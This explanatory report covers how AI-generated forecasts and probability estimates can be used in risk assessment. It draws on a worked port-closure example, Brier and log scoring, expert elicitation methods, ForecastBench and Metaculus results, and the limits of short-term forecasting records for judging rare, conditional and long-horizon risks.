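# Using AI-generated forecasts and probability estimates in risk assessment

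## What does a risk assessment need, and which parts do AI systems now supply?

A risk assessment describes what could go wrong with a plan, place or piece of equipment, how likely each mishap is, and how much harm it would do. Engineers, insurers, regulators and public authorities have long based these assessments on accident records, tests, models and expert judgement. Some now also consult large language models (LLMs), AI systems that are trained on large amounts of text and can give probabilities in their written answers. In this report, an AI estimate is a probability or quantity produced by an LLM or by a forecasting system built on one.

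### Scenarios, likelihoods and consequences

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario gets a row in a table, with its probability and a measure of its damage, and they defined risk as the whole table. They disliked the shorthand "probability times consequence" because it can give a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance the same value.

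Multiplying probability by damage is still useful. As the TU Delft textbook chapter *Definition of Risk* explains, a probability per year times a damage in euros gives an expected loss in euros per year, which a manager can compare with a budget. In *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, Paté-Cornell (2025) considers expected loss insufficient for a risk-averse decision-maker, who gives extreme outcomes more weight than the average does.

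The probability used in a risk assessment can largely determine the decision. In an invented case, a port authority wants the annual probability that its port closes for longer than seven days. Comparable ports had 6 such closures in 300 port-years (a port-year is one port observed for one year), or 2%. A published expert panel estimates 5%, and three AI systems give about 12%. If a long closure costs $50 million, the expected loss is $1 million a year at 2%, $2.5 million at 5% and $6 million at 12%. A second access channel that costs $3 million a year and prevents nearly every long closure would be worth buying on expected loss at 12%, but not at 2% or 5%. A very cautious authority might still buy it at 5%.

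Some regulators use a fixed limit instead. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, requires that failures that would prevent a safe landing occur less than once per billion flight hours (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*). Kaplan and Garrick were wary of the idea of an acceptable risk. They argued that people can only accept or reject an option as a whole, with its costs, benefits and risks, and that even a small risk is unacceptable if another option brings the same benefit with less risk.

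### What people ask of an AI system

"Will this port close for more than seven days between 1 January and 31 December 2027?" is a resolvable question because its answer will become known on a stated date by a stated rule. The answer to "What is the annual probability of such a closure?" is a latent quantity, a rate or probability in a risk model that no single outcome reveals, though people often treat the two questions as the same. The answer to "What could close the port for more than a week?" is a list of scenarios. An LLM will answer all three questions in the same fluent tone, but only its answer to the first can be scored directly.

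To score that forecast, the authority waits until the end of 2027 and compares. The outcome does not exist yet, so it cannot sit in anyone's training data. The Forecasting Research Institute, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, gives this as a reason to test LLMs on future events. (The institute runs ForecastBench, a public test that scores AI systems and people on such questions.)

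The annual probability can't be checked against a single outcome. A year without a closure is almost as likely if the true rate is 12% as if it is 2%. Ten such years in a row would help only somewhat, since the chance of that is about 82% at a 2% rate and about 28% at a 12% rate. By then the port will have new cranes, new owners and perhaps a different climate, so the rate itself will have changed.

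In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) also point out that many latent quantities are conditional on assumptions. One example is the chance that an attacker with specified skills succeeds against a specified defence. An analyst can vary the assumptions indefinitely and get a new quantity each time, and any actual attack is compatible with a wide range of underlying success rates. Lorenz and Fritz therefore rely on indirect tests. They check whether the same estimator does well on similar quantities with known values, and whether its estimates move in the right direction when it receives more evidence. Failing either test disqualifies the estimator, but passing both does not prove that any particular estimate is right.

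Risk models contain many quantities that have to be estimated. Murray and colleagues at SaferAI break the risk from AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability of success at each step of the attack, and the damage per success. Few people are expert in both AI and the relevant type of harm, so the team compares LLMs' answers with those of human experts and then explores using LLMs to estimate these values.

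A list of scenarios is even harder to grade, because a scenario that never happens may have belonged on the list just as much as one that does. The most serious defect is an omission, and people usually discover it when the missing scenario occurs. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US assessment of nuclear plant accidents, worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of. Kaplan and Garrick replied that the analyst should add an "other" row and assign it a probability, using as evidence the years of operation in which no unlisted scenario has occurred. This is a sensible way to include omissions in the calculation, but the port authority can't use it to judge whether an LLM's list of twenty scenarios is a good one.

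### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often an event has happened in a defined set of comparable past cases, called the reference class. The port's base rate is 6 divided by 300, or 2%, and depends on which ports someone decided to count as comparable. Ports on the same storm-prone coast would resemble this one more closely but would supply fewer port-years, perhaps too few to include a single long closure.

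Kaplan and Garrick worked through the same problem for unexpected turbine shutdowns at a power plant. The analyst has general knowledge of the turbine's design, the plant's own record (so many events in so many years), and the records of other plants judged similar. Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence, combines them. General knowledge and the similar plants supply a starting range for the frequency, and the plant's own record then shifts and narrows it. The result is a curve over possible frequencies, because the true one remains uncertain. For the port, six closures in 300 port-years give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7% to 4.3% from chance alone, assuming the closures were independent. If one hurricane had shut three of the ports at once, the interval would be wider.

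The two authors also insisted on distinguishing frequency from probability, which people mix up. A frequency is the measurable result of repeated trials, even imagined ones, while a probability expresses a state of knowledge. They held that two rational observers with identical evidence must assign identical probabilities. On that view, the spread between 2%, 5% and 12% needs an explanation, which could be different evidence, different readings of the question, or a mistake in reasoning.

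Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a forecaster is well calibrated, events given a 10% probability happen about one time in ten. Checking calibration takes many forecasts. A well-calibrated forecaster may still not be very useful. For example, one who gives every port a 2% risk may be right on average but unable to tell a sheltered harbour from an exposed one.

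The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with an event coded as 1 and a non-event as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose two forecasters each cover 50 port-years, and one long closure occurs.

| Forecast for every port-year | Each of 49 years without a closure | The year with a closure | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.02² = 0.0004 | 0.98² = 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
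| 12% | 0.12² = 0.0144 | 0.88² = 0.7744 | 0.0296 |

The 2% forecaster has the better score when there is one closure in the 50 port-years. If there were six, the 12% forecaster would win with the lower score, 0.1056 against 0.1156. The score measures how close the forecasts were to what happened, so comparing forecasters requires outcomes, and enough of them that one unlucky year does not decide the ranking.

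### What an expert panel does, and what it costs

Where records are thin, assessors turn to experts, but unstructured expert opinion has a poor reputation. *Improving the Reliability of Judgements* (2022) reviews research finding that when people give a range they are 90% sure contains the answer, it typically does so half the time or less. The review also finds that years of experience and standing among peers are poor guides to who will judge well under uncertainty, and that in meetings senior people tend to dominate junior ones who are often more accurate. The usual remedy is structured expert elicitation, a fixed procedure for obtaining, discussing and combining experts' numerical judgements.

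The best-known version is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Each expert receives the same briefing and independently writes down an estimate and the reasons for it. A facilitator then circulates an anonymous summary of where the panel agrees, where it disagrees and what the outliers argue. The experts revise their estimates after reading the summary, and the rounds continue until the estimates settle. Anonymity lets a junior engineer contradict a famous one without having to do it face to face.

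The IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) is a modified Delphi with two rounds. It puts each question in four parts:

1. What is the lowest plausible value?
2. What is the highest plausible value?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the truth lies between your lowest and highest values?

The questions come in this order because an expert who names a best guess first tends to anchor on it and set the bounds too close to it. Experts also choose their own confidence level, because people are less overconfident that way than when they are asked for a 90% range. The facilitator then widens or narrows every range to a common level, often 80%. If an expert on the port panel gives a lower bound of 3%, an upper bound of 9%, a best guess of 5% and a confidence level of 60%, the facilitator multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/60,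 and the range becomes about 2.3% to 10.3%. After the discussion, each expert gives a second estimate in private. The experts don't have to agree, since the facilitator combines their final numbers mathematically.

Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, ran such a panel by email on 14 measurable events at the Great Barrier Reef, so they could score the estimates afterwards. The pooled group estimates almost always beat the individual ones. The discussion also caught errors. One participant estimated an average of 60 crown-of-thorns starfish per survey tow, then looked at the data again and corrected it to 0.6. The measured value was 0.14. Two of the 14 questions turned out to be ambiguous despite careful wording, and the facilitator clarified them between rounds.

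The exercise took about five weeks, from 1 March to 4 April 2016, not counting recruitment and the months before all the results were in. The researchers invited 305 people; 76 completed the first round and 58 the second. A typical three-round Delphi study takes longer, three to four months according to Lorenz and Fritz, and each expert may charge several hundred dollars an hour. NUREG-1150, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's risk assessment of five nuclear plants, is an extreme case that involved several hundred experts over several years. When the evidence changes, there is seldom money to reconvene the panel. An LLM can answer the same questions in minutes, and again the next day with new evidence, which explains much of the interest in LLMs as panel members.

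### How a forecasting system arrives at a number

The simplest way to get an AI estimate is to type a question into a chatbot with no search tool. The estimate then depends on what the model learned in training and how the question is worded. Purpose-built forecasting systems do more. *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds, January 2026) describes how the company Cassi produced its entry for ForecastBench.

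For the question about 2027, Cassi's system would work roughly as follows. An LLM first splits the question into sub-questions and search queries, such as how often the channel has silted up, whether a dockworkers' contract expires that year, and what the seasonal storm outlooks are. The system retrieves current web pages and discards irrelevant or stale ones. Several models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 in the version Cassi described) each produce a forecast from the remaining pages, and another LLM reads their reasoning and issues the final probability. If the question comes from a prediction platform, where people bet or vote on outcomes, the system also compares its forecast with the current price. If the two differ widely, an LLM may revise the forecast, so part of the final number can come from a human crowd.

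Other teams use different methods. xAI gave its model web search, a search of posts on X and a tool for running code, then averaged eight of its forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that chooses each new search based on what earlier ones found, uses a supervising LLM to reconcile several forecasts, and then applies a statistical correction. Such a correction uses a curve fitted to past results. If events to which a system gave 80% have happened 90% of the time, the curve raises its later 80% forecasts. Cassi omits this step, having found that current LLMs are already broadly calibrated. Averaging or otherwise combining several forecasts is very common. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, reports that 86% of the winning bots in an autumn 2025 tournament did it.

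The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the general design had changed little by July 2026, though the results had improved enough to support the claim in its title. Superforecasters are people selected for an outstanding record on resolvable questions.

The same system will also estimate the port's annual closure probability if someone asks for it. It can still use sub-questions, searches and averaging, but its answer can't be compared with a market price, because no market trades a rate that never resolves. The statistical correction can't be fitted either, because there are no past outcomes of that kind. The 12% would have the same format as a forecast about 2027, but without these two checks.

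## How accurate are AI forecasts on questions whose answers become known?

In mid-2026 the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as the best human forecasters on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The evidence comes mainly from two public tests, ForecastBench and the tournaments on the online forecasting platform Metaculus. Both tests have gaps. The systems that top them are specialised and do much better than a chatbot with no search tool.

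### How ForecastBench scores its forecasters

Each round of ForecastBench has 500 questions. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data series on armed conflict, the economy, share prices and Wikipedia pages. The other half are market questions, which come from four forecasting platforms (Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative). The Forecasting Research Institute regards market questions as the better test of human-like skill, because many call for judgement about a one-off event. Doing well on dataset questions mostly depends on looking up a series and working out its base rate, which suits LLMs.

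The accuracy of human forecasters and current AI systems is hard to compare because they answered different questions. Thirty-nine superforecasters gave forecasts on 21 July 2024, and according to Bastani and colleagues, none of their questions overlap with those the latest models answered. Raw Brier scores would favour whichever group had the easier questions, so ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the squared error.

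*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, explains how the main leaderboard adjusts for difficulty on market questions. A question's difficulty is the squared error of the market's price on the day the forecasts are due. Suppose the price implies 30% and a forecaster says 40%. If the event happens, the market's squared error is 0.49 and the forecaster's is 0.36, so the adjusted score is 0.36 − 0.49 = −0.13. If it doesn't happen, the errors are 0.09 and 0.16, and the adjusted score is +0.07. A forecaster whose average is below zero has beaten the market, and one who repeats that day's price scores exactly zero.

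ForecastBench then converts the average into a Brier Index, on which perfect forecasts score 100 and answering 50% to every question scores 50. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts were two years old and could not have changed. The pool of questions had become harder, which lowered everyone's index. Figures from the same day can therefore be compared with each other, but not with figures from other months.

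There are two main leaderboards. The tournament leaderboard accepts any method, including web search, extra training and combinations of models. It weights the dataset and market halves equally, and a system appears there 50 days after it enters. The baseline leaderboard ranks models that receive the question without news or a market price. The institute plans to retire the baseline leaderboard.

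A preliminary leaderboard also ranks new submissions after about ten days, using only dataset questions. Some commentators have cited it as proof that AI has caught up with superforecasters. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects to this in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)*. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median in March 2026, but only one was by mid-April, and Good Judgment called the earlier result noise. By July, 17 submissions were above the median, which is harder to dismiss as noise.

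### The parity claim and its critics

In January 2026 superforecasters led the tournament leaderboard by 0.017 Brier points, and Bastani and colleagues projected that AI systems would match them in November. In July, ahead of that projection, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system came closest, with a p-value of 0.41. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. The p-values for entries from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecaster median.

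A high p-value means only that the data can't separate the two, not that they are equal. There is also less human data than the size of the benchmark suggests. Dominus counts 521 resolved dataset questions for the superforecasters but only 57 resolved market questions, and those 57 determine half of their overall score.

The institute listed the main caveats. It last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. The confidence intervals overlap heavily, and the results are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. The ranking could still change as more questions resolve.

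Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* treats the 2024 date as nearly disqualifying. It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, whereas Good Judgment normally relies on teams that discuss and revise theirs. The company also says the 2024 participants had too many questions and too little time, and that each question had about eight forecasters, while even its smallest commissions use 16 or more.

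Good Judgment is defending its product, but its point about teams is good. The age of the superforecasters' forecasts is a problem for the comparison, which now spans two years and two separate sets of questions, but not for the forecasts themselves, which were made before the events they predicted. People may also have improved since then, partly by using LLMs. Metaculus (2026), in a review of AI forecasting, cites an experiment with 991 participants in which an LLM assistant made human forecasts 24–28% more accurate.

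The comparison across question sets looks fairly reliable, at least for the market questions. Dominus checked whether the superforecasters had happened to get questions on which beating the market is unusually easy. Correcting for the mix of questions made a negligible difference, moving their adjusted score from −0.0173 to −0.0179, slightly in their favour.

Good Judgment also doubts that market questions are as novel as the institute suggests. Two of the institute's own examples were whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. Sports and climate databases provide much of the information needed to answer both.

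Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* reports another problem, which superforecasters raised in a survey the institute published in February 2026. New AI entries arrive every two weeks, and with enough attempts one will eventually pass a fixed human score by luck. The median superforecaster in the survey expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028.

A commenter on an earlier Forecasting Research Institute announcement pointed out that the test compared a single LLM with the median of a crowd, which usually beats most of the crowd's members. This makes the test harder for AI, though it matters less for Cassi's system, which already combines several models.

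The institute plans a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions that ask for a range of values. The new round would address the age of the human forecasts, but Good Judgment expects the flaw in the earlier round to remain if the superforecasters again work alone. Until the new results appear, "parity" on ForecastBench means that 2026 systems match the accuracy of forecasts 39 people made in July 2024.

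### Does a system improve on the price it sees?

ForecastBench gives forecasters a market price for each market question, taken ten days before the forecasts are due, which makes scores on the market half of the benchmark easy to misread. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance of a long port closure in 2027 at 4%, and the port authority asks an AI system for its own estimate. If the system finds the price and answers 4%, the authority learns nothing it couldn't have read from the market, and it may even mistake the two figures for independent estimates. Yet a system that does this on many questions will score almost the same as the market, which is usually a good score because the price combines what many traders know.

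Some models come close to copying the market price. The institute found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it saw, and that it submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions. Cassi's system checks its forecast against the price, and this step improved its Brier score by nearly 0.01 in the version that Bastani and colleagues described.

Dominus calculated how much the market price helps AI forecasts by comparing ForecastBench's own baseline models on the same questions with and without it. Their median Brier Index is 51.5 without the price, barely better than answering 50% every time, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored about 70.9, so the models' changes to it made the forecasts slightly less accurate on average.

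Dominus then tested every forecaster that had at least 50 resolved market questions, using data up to 11 August 2026. Of 527 forecasters, 442 scored significantly worse than the market price. After a correction for running so many tests at once, none scored significantly better.

The headline count slightly understates how well the entries did. Dominus describes it as a comparison with the price the forecasters were shown, but the test's scores use the price on the due date, which is ten days newer and somewhat more accurate. Copying the older price would score about 0.008 Brier points worse. The 527 entries also include some very weak ones, which scored about the same as always answering 50%. A fairer count compares the 273 entries on the published leaderboard with the older price. Of these, 204 (75%) did no better than copying that price.

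The two forecasters that stand out are Cassi's system, with an average adjusted score of −0.0220, and the superforecaster median, with −0.0173. Tested on their own, both beat the market (p = 0.004 and p = 0.017, respectively). Dominus thinks it fair to test them separately because other people had singled them out before the analysis began. That reason is sound for the superforecasters, who have been the benchmark's human standard since 2024, but weaker for Cassi's system, which the institute singled out because it was already at the top of much the same data. The system's result is promising, but a new set of questions would be a better test.

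The superforecasters also saw the prices and mentioned them in some of their written reasons. Starting from a price is sensible, but a risk assessor needs to know whether the forecaster then improves on it.

*Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on the US Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions since November 2024. An AI system did about as well as the market, but superforecasters did better. According to its own explanation, the system had relied heavily on market trackers. The test is small because the Fed makes only eight scheduled decisions a year, and the outcomes of many are nearly certain beforehand. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, superforecasters put the probability of a cut at 100%, and the market put it in the low 90s. If the market was at 92%, the superforecasters' Brier score on that decision was better by 0.0064 points.

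A more useful test combines the system's forecast with the market price and checks whether the mixture is more accurate than the price alone. If the system had only copied the price, mixing the two would change nothing, so any gain must come from information or reasoning that the market lacked. *AIA Forecaster*, from a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater, ran this test on 1,610 questions from heavily traded prediction markets. The system alone was slightly less accurate than the market, but the mixture was more accurate than the market. An organisation with access to a good price would therefore have done better to adjust it with the AI estimate than to replace it.

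The same system scored 0.108 on two ForecastBench rounds, against 0.111 for the superforecaster median. Those questions had already resolved, so a search could turn up an article that gave away the answer, a problem known as leakage. Metaculus's review says the researchers measured leakage in 1.65% of search results, and Metaculus considers their work the most careful of the retrospective claims to superforecaster accuracy. A live test in August 2025 avoided the problem but covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's accuracy from the market's.

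### Bots against professionals on Metaculus

Metaculus runs a test that avoids several of Good Judgment's complaints. Each season, a team of professional forecasters answers new questions at the same time as the bots. Metaculus calls these forecasters Pros and chooses them for their track records. The Pros can see and discuss one another's forecasts, but Metaculus hides them from the bots, which therefore can't copy them.

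In spring 2026, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The questions included how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock-market listing by 15 March. According to its spring report, Metaculus picked the ten bots that did best on the other 198 questions and combined their forecasts into one team forecast, so a bot couldn't get onto the team through a lucky run on the 99 questions used to compare the team with the Pros.

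The score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the bots' probability for what happened divided by the Pros' probability. If an event happens after the bots gave it 50% and the Pros 60%, the score is 100 × ln(0.50/0.60), or about −18. A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. The summer figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), which covers the latest season.

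| Season | Bot team's average score against the Pros | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 | 95% interval −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 | 95% interval −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 | 95% interval −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.0 | 95% interval −28.6 to −11.4 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 95% interval −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 (no detectable difference) |

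The Pros have led in every season, but their lead in 2026 is too small to distinguish from luck. This narrow lead is probably the best evidence for parity, because the human forecasts are new and come from a team. It also weakens an argument Good Judgment made in July, when the company cited Metaculus's finding that Pros had won every quarterly contest by a large margin. That was true of the results published by then, but not of the two seasons that followed.

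People still do better than bots in individual rankings, though less so than before. Nine of the ten Pros beat every bot in spring, and four did in summer. Bot quality also varies widely. Wilson reports that a team of all 274 summer bots scored −12.08 against the Pros, far worse than the team of ten bots.

The Metaculus Cup is a looser contest. Anyone can enter, people and bots are ranked together, and a season has about fifty questions. In spring 2026, humans came first and second and a bot from the start-up Preseen came third, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*. Forecasters on Metaculus then put the chance that a bot would win the summer Cup at 15%.

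A bot was leading the Cup by 20 August, according to the standings in de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). A year earlier, de Neufville had written that LLMs could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. He now thinks they are close, though he also works with Preseen. On 5 September an AI won the Cup for the first time, and other AIs took second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

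The win is a milestone, but with only fifty questions, luck could have greatly affected the result. When Astral Codex Ten compared the spring results with the interim summer standings, only two of the humans and two of the bots from the spring top ten were in the top ten again. One Preseen bot had dropped to 40th. The match between teams is better evidence because it has about twice as many questions and its bots are selected using a separate set of questions.

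### Trading profits

Start-ups also cite trading profits as evidence that their forecasts are accurate. One of Preseen's founders says he used AI to turn $35 into about $1.9 million in seven months on Kalshi, a US prediction market. FutureSearch, another forecasting company, reports a 6% gain since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio. A founder told the blog Astral Codex Ten that his company was beating the stock market by 25%. The blog's author believed these accounts, and they may well be true, but they come from people who sell forecasts, and founders whose bots lost money have little reason to talk about it.

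Even audited profits would not measure accuracy on an assigned question, because a trader can skip thousands of markets and bet only on the few where the price looks wrong, and can also profit by reacting faster than others. A port authority needs an answer about its own port, whether or not that question suits the system. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat his results, because his AI had already made most of the easy profits and similar bots were now competing for the rest.

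### What the record covers

The record is strongest for yes/no questions with short horizons. ForecastBench accepts forecasts for dates up to ten years ahead, but it only began in 2024, so its longer forecasts have not been scored yet. The spring questions on Metaculus all resolved between January and May 2026. Of these, 31% asked for a number and 13% offered several options instead of a yes/no answer. Roughly half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so traders already consider them nearly settled. This record may not support estimates of rare or distant events.

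AI systems are known to be weaker on conditional questions, such as how likely a long port closure is if the dockworkers strike. Risk models contain many probabilities of this form. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that, according to researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in a test roughly a year earlier. The researchers, who are preparing a new test, thought that the systems had improved since then but were still behind top superforecasters.

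The top leaderboard results also come from specialised systems. In a 2025 bot tournament, the five best specialised bots beat a plain bot by 5 to 11 points per question on Metaculus's scale of relative accuracy. Plain models improve by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus equates the specialised bots' advantage with around nine months of model progress. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems.

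Even Metaculus's plain bots do more than most people do with a chatbot. They search the news, follow a prompt of about 30 lines to describe the status quo and a scenario leading to each outcome, and combine five forecasts. The best of them came 18th of 173 in the spring bot tournament. In the spring Metaculus Cup, one of these bots ranked 33rd against 1,130 people, but most entrants answer only some of the questions. Among the 54 people who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, the bot also ranked 33rd, in the lower half.

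Settings also affect accuracy. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at the higher setting. GPT-5.1's average score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Search matters even more. When the AIA Forecaster's developers removed it in a live test, the system's error, measured by Brier score, became 3.6 times as high. Someone who asks a chatbot the port question with search switched off is using something much closer to ForecastBench's bare baseline models, which scored 51.5, than to Cassi's system.

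## Can a good forecasting record vouch for estimates of rare and distant events?

A good record on short-term questions is fair evidence that a forecasting system can tell likely events from unlikely ones. But it is very weak evidence that the system can tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk, because confusing the two hardly changes its score. Risk assessments contain many such small probabilities. Suppose the port authority also wants the annual probability that an explosion at its fuel terminal destroys the port, at a cost of $5 billion. An AI system gives an estimate of 1%, but the true rate is 0.1%.

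### What a tenfold error costs the forecaster

If an event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected Brier score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The first term comes from chance alone and applies even to a perfect forecaster, while the second is the penalty for getting the probability wrong. For the fuel terminal, that penalty is (0.01 − 0.001)², or about 0.00008. The gap between AI systems and superforecasters on ForecastBench in January 2026 was 0.017, about 200 times as large. A system could therefore make this tenfold error on every rare event with almost no effect on its ranking.

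The Brier score also penalizes overstatements and understatements of the same size equally. Saying 0.1% when the true probability is 1% carries the same expected penalty, 0.00008, as saying 1% when it is 0.1%, though the understatement could cost the port far more. The logarithmic score that Metaculus uses penalizes the understatement more heavily, with an expected penalty of about 1.4 points, compared with 0.7 for the overstatement. But the 95% interval around the bot team's spring 2026 result was about seven points wide, so errors of this size would be too small to detect there too.

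*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) shows how a test score can rank forecasters misleadingly. In its example, a test has 50 coin-flip questions and 50 questions about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster perfectly predicts which rare events will happen but says 50% for every coin flip, and scores 0.125, where lower is better. Another says 5% for every rare event but does somewhat better than chance on the coin flips, and scores about 0.1. The test ranks the second forecaster higher, although a risk assessor would much prefer the first.

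Calibration can mislead as well. In another of their examples, 100 cardinals enter a conclave and one becomes pope. A forecaster who gives each cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, but the forecast doesn't show which cardinals are more likely to win. One who gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual pope, and 0.5% to everyone else looks badly calibrated, because 20% of the front-runners won. The Brier score is better for the second, more useful forecast, but only by 0.0014.

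### How many cases would settle it

Counting events is a more direct test. If 300 independent terminal-years pass without an explosion, the rate is probably below 1%, since a 1% rate would produce such a run only about 5% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives this 95% bound approximately. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 independent terminal-years without an explosion.

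A forecasting platform could test a system's small probabilities as a group by collecting thousands of questions on different subjects to which the system gave about 0.1%, then checking whether roughly one in a thousand of the events happened. A system that overestimated the risk of explosions and underestimated the risk of floods could still pass. Errors in recording outcomes are a bigger obstacle. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% when an AI search tool decides how questions turned out. Among 3,000 questions with a true rate of 0.1%, about three of the events would happen, but the tool would record 30 to 150 outcomes incorrectly.

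The difference between a 0.1% and a 1% annual chance of an explosion is hard to measure, but the port authority can't ignore it. The expected loss is $5 million a year at the lower rate and $50 million at the higher one. If moving the fuel tanks costs $15 million a year and removes the danger, the move is worth making only at the higher rate. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one explosion is about 3% at the lower rate and about 26% at the higher one.

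Real policy questions also depend on differences this small. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters on the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI systems matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the estimate was 1.25%, falling to 0.4% if AI companies and DNA suppliers adopted certain safeguards.

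The case for those safeguards rests on differences of about one percentage point. If the true risk were 1.5%, a forecaster who said 0.3% would score, on average, only about 0.00014 Brier points worse than one who said 1.5%. A year without an epidemic wouldn't show which estimate was right either. Most participants in the survey expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. That mistake doesn't make the 1.5% wrong, but it is a reason for caution about the panel's other answers, which nobody can check.

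### Events far in the future

A long horizon adds another difficulty because a trend has time to break. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) gave LLMs the start of a series of numbers and asked for five percentiles of its later values, from the 10th to the 90th. One data set consisted of 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962, before there was a vaccine. The models saw 12 weeks of rising cases but were not told what the numbers represented. More capable models were more accurate than less capable ones when forecasting two weeks ahead, with a rank correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy. They were less accurate at twenty weeks (−0.41), a span that includes the peak and the decline.

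The more capable models detected accelerating growth and raised their 90th percentile accordingly, while their 10th percentile hardly moved. When the outbreak began to decline, the 90th percentile was far above the actual count. The effect seems to require accelerating growth. The correlation was −0.62 in simulated epidemics that grew exponentially and then fell, but +0.61 in series that grew linearly before a similar fall.

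The choice of score can hide this failure. Merrill and colleagues used the continuous ranked probability score, which squares the gap between the forecast and the outcome at every threshold and adds up the results. For a cumulative forecast distribution F and an outcome y, the score is ∫(F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz, where 1[z ≥ y] is 1 for thresholds at or above the outcome and 0 below it. On quantities that often collapse in a strategy-game simulation, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.50 by this measure. When the researchers turned the same forecasts into answers to yes/no questions, the correlation was +0.50. ForecastBench has so far asked only yes/no questions.

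Telling the models what the numbers represented improved their forecasts for COVID-19 but not for hyperinflation. When Claude Opus 4.6 forecast Brazilian prices from the late 1980s, it wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them but still followed the trend, and its median forecasts were about seven million times too high.

These results don't establish how often such failures occur in practice. The researchers chose the COVID-19, housing and hyperinflation data because growth had reversed in each, though they applied no such filter to the measles seasons. They also tested plain models, mostly at minimal reasoning effort, rather than specialised systems with search. For some users, an upper estimate that is too high may be the less harmful mistake. The higher 90th percentiles came closer in the severe measles seasons, which are the ones a hospital has to prepare for. A 90th percentile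 is also far less extreme than a one-in-a-thousand event.

It is also hard to judge human forecasters' long-term estimates by their short-term records. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* revisits a 2022 tournament in which 169 experts and superforecasters estimated risks to humanity up to 2100. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. Participants' accuracy on those 38 barely correlated with their estimates of the long-term risks, so it gives little help in deciding whether to trust the forecasters who fear catastrophe or those who don't.

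Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing changes" and "the current trend continues". The institute says this is partly because there were many questions about unlikely events that did not happen. A rule that never predicts a disaster will score well until a disaster happens.

### Questions that begin with "if"

A conditional estimate has even less data behind it. If dockworkers strike in one year out of ten, 300 port-years contain only about 30 strike years. If none of those had an explosion, the upper bound on the rate during strikes would be about 10%, compared with 1% for all years.

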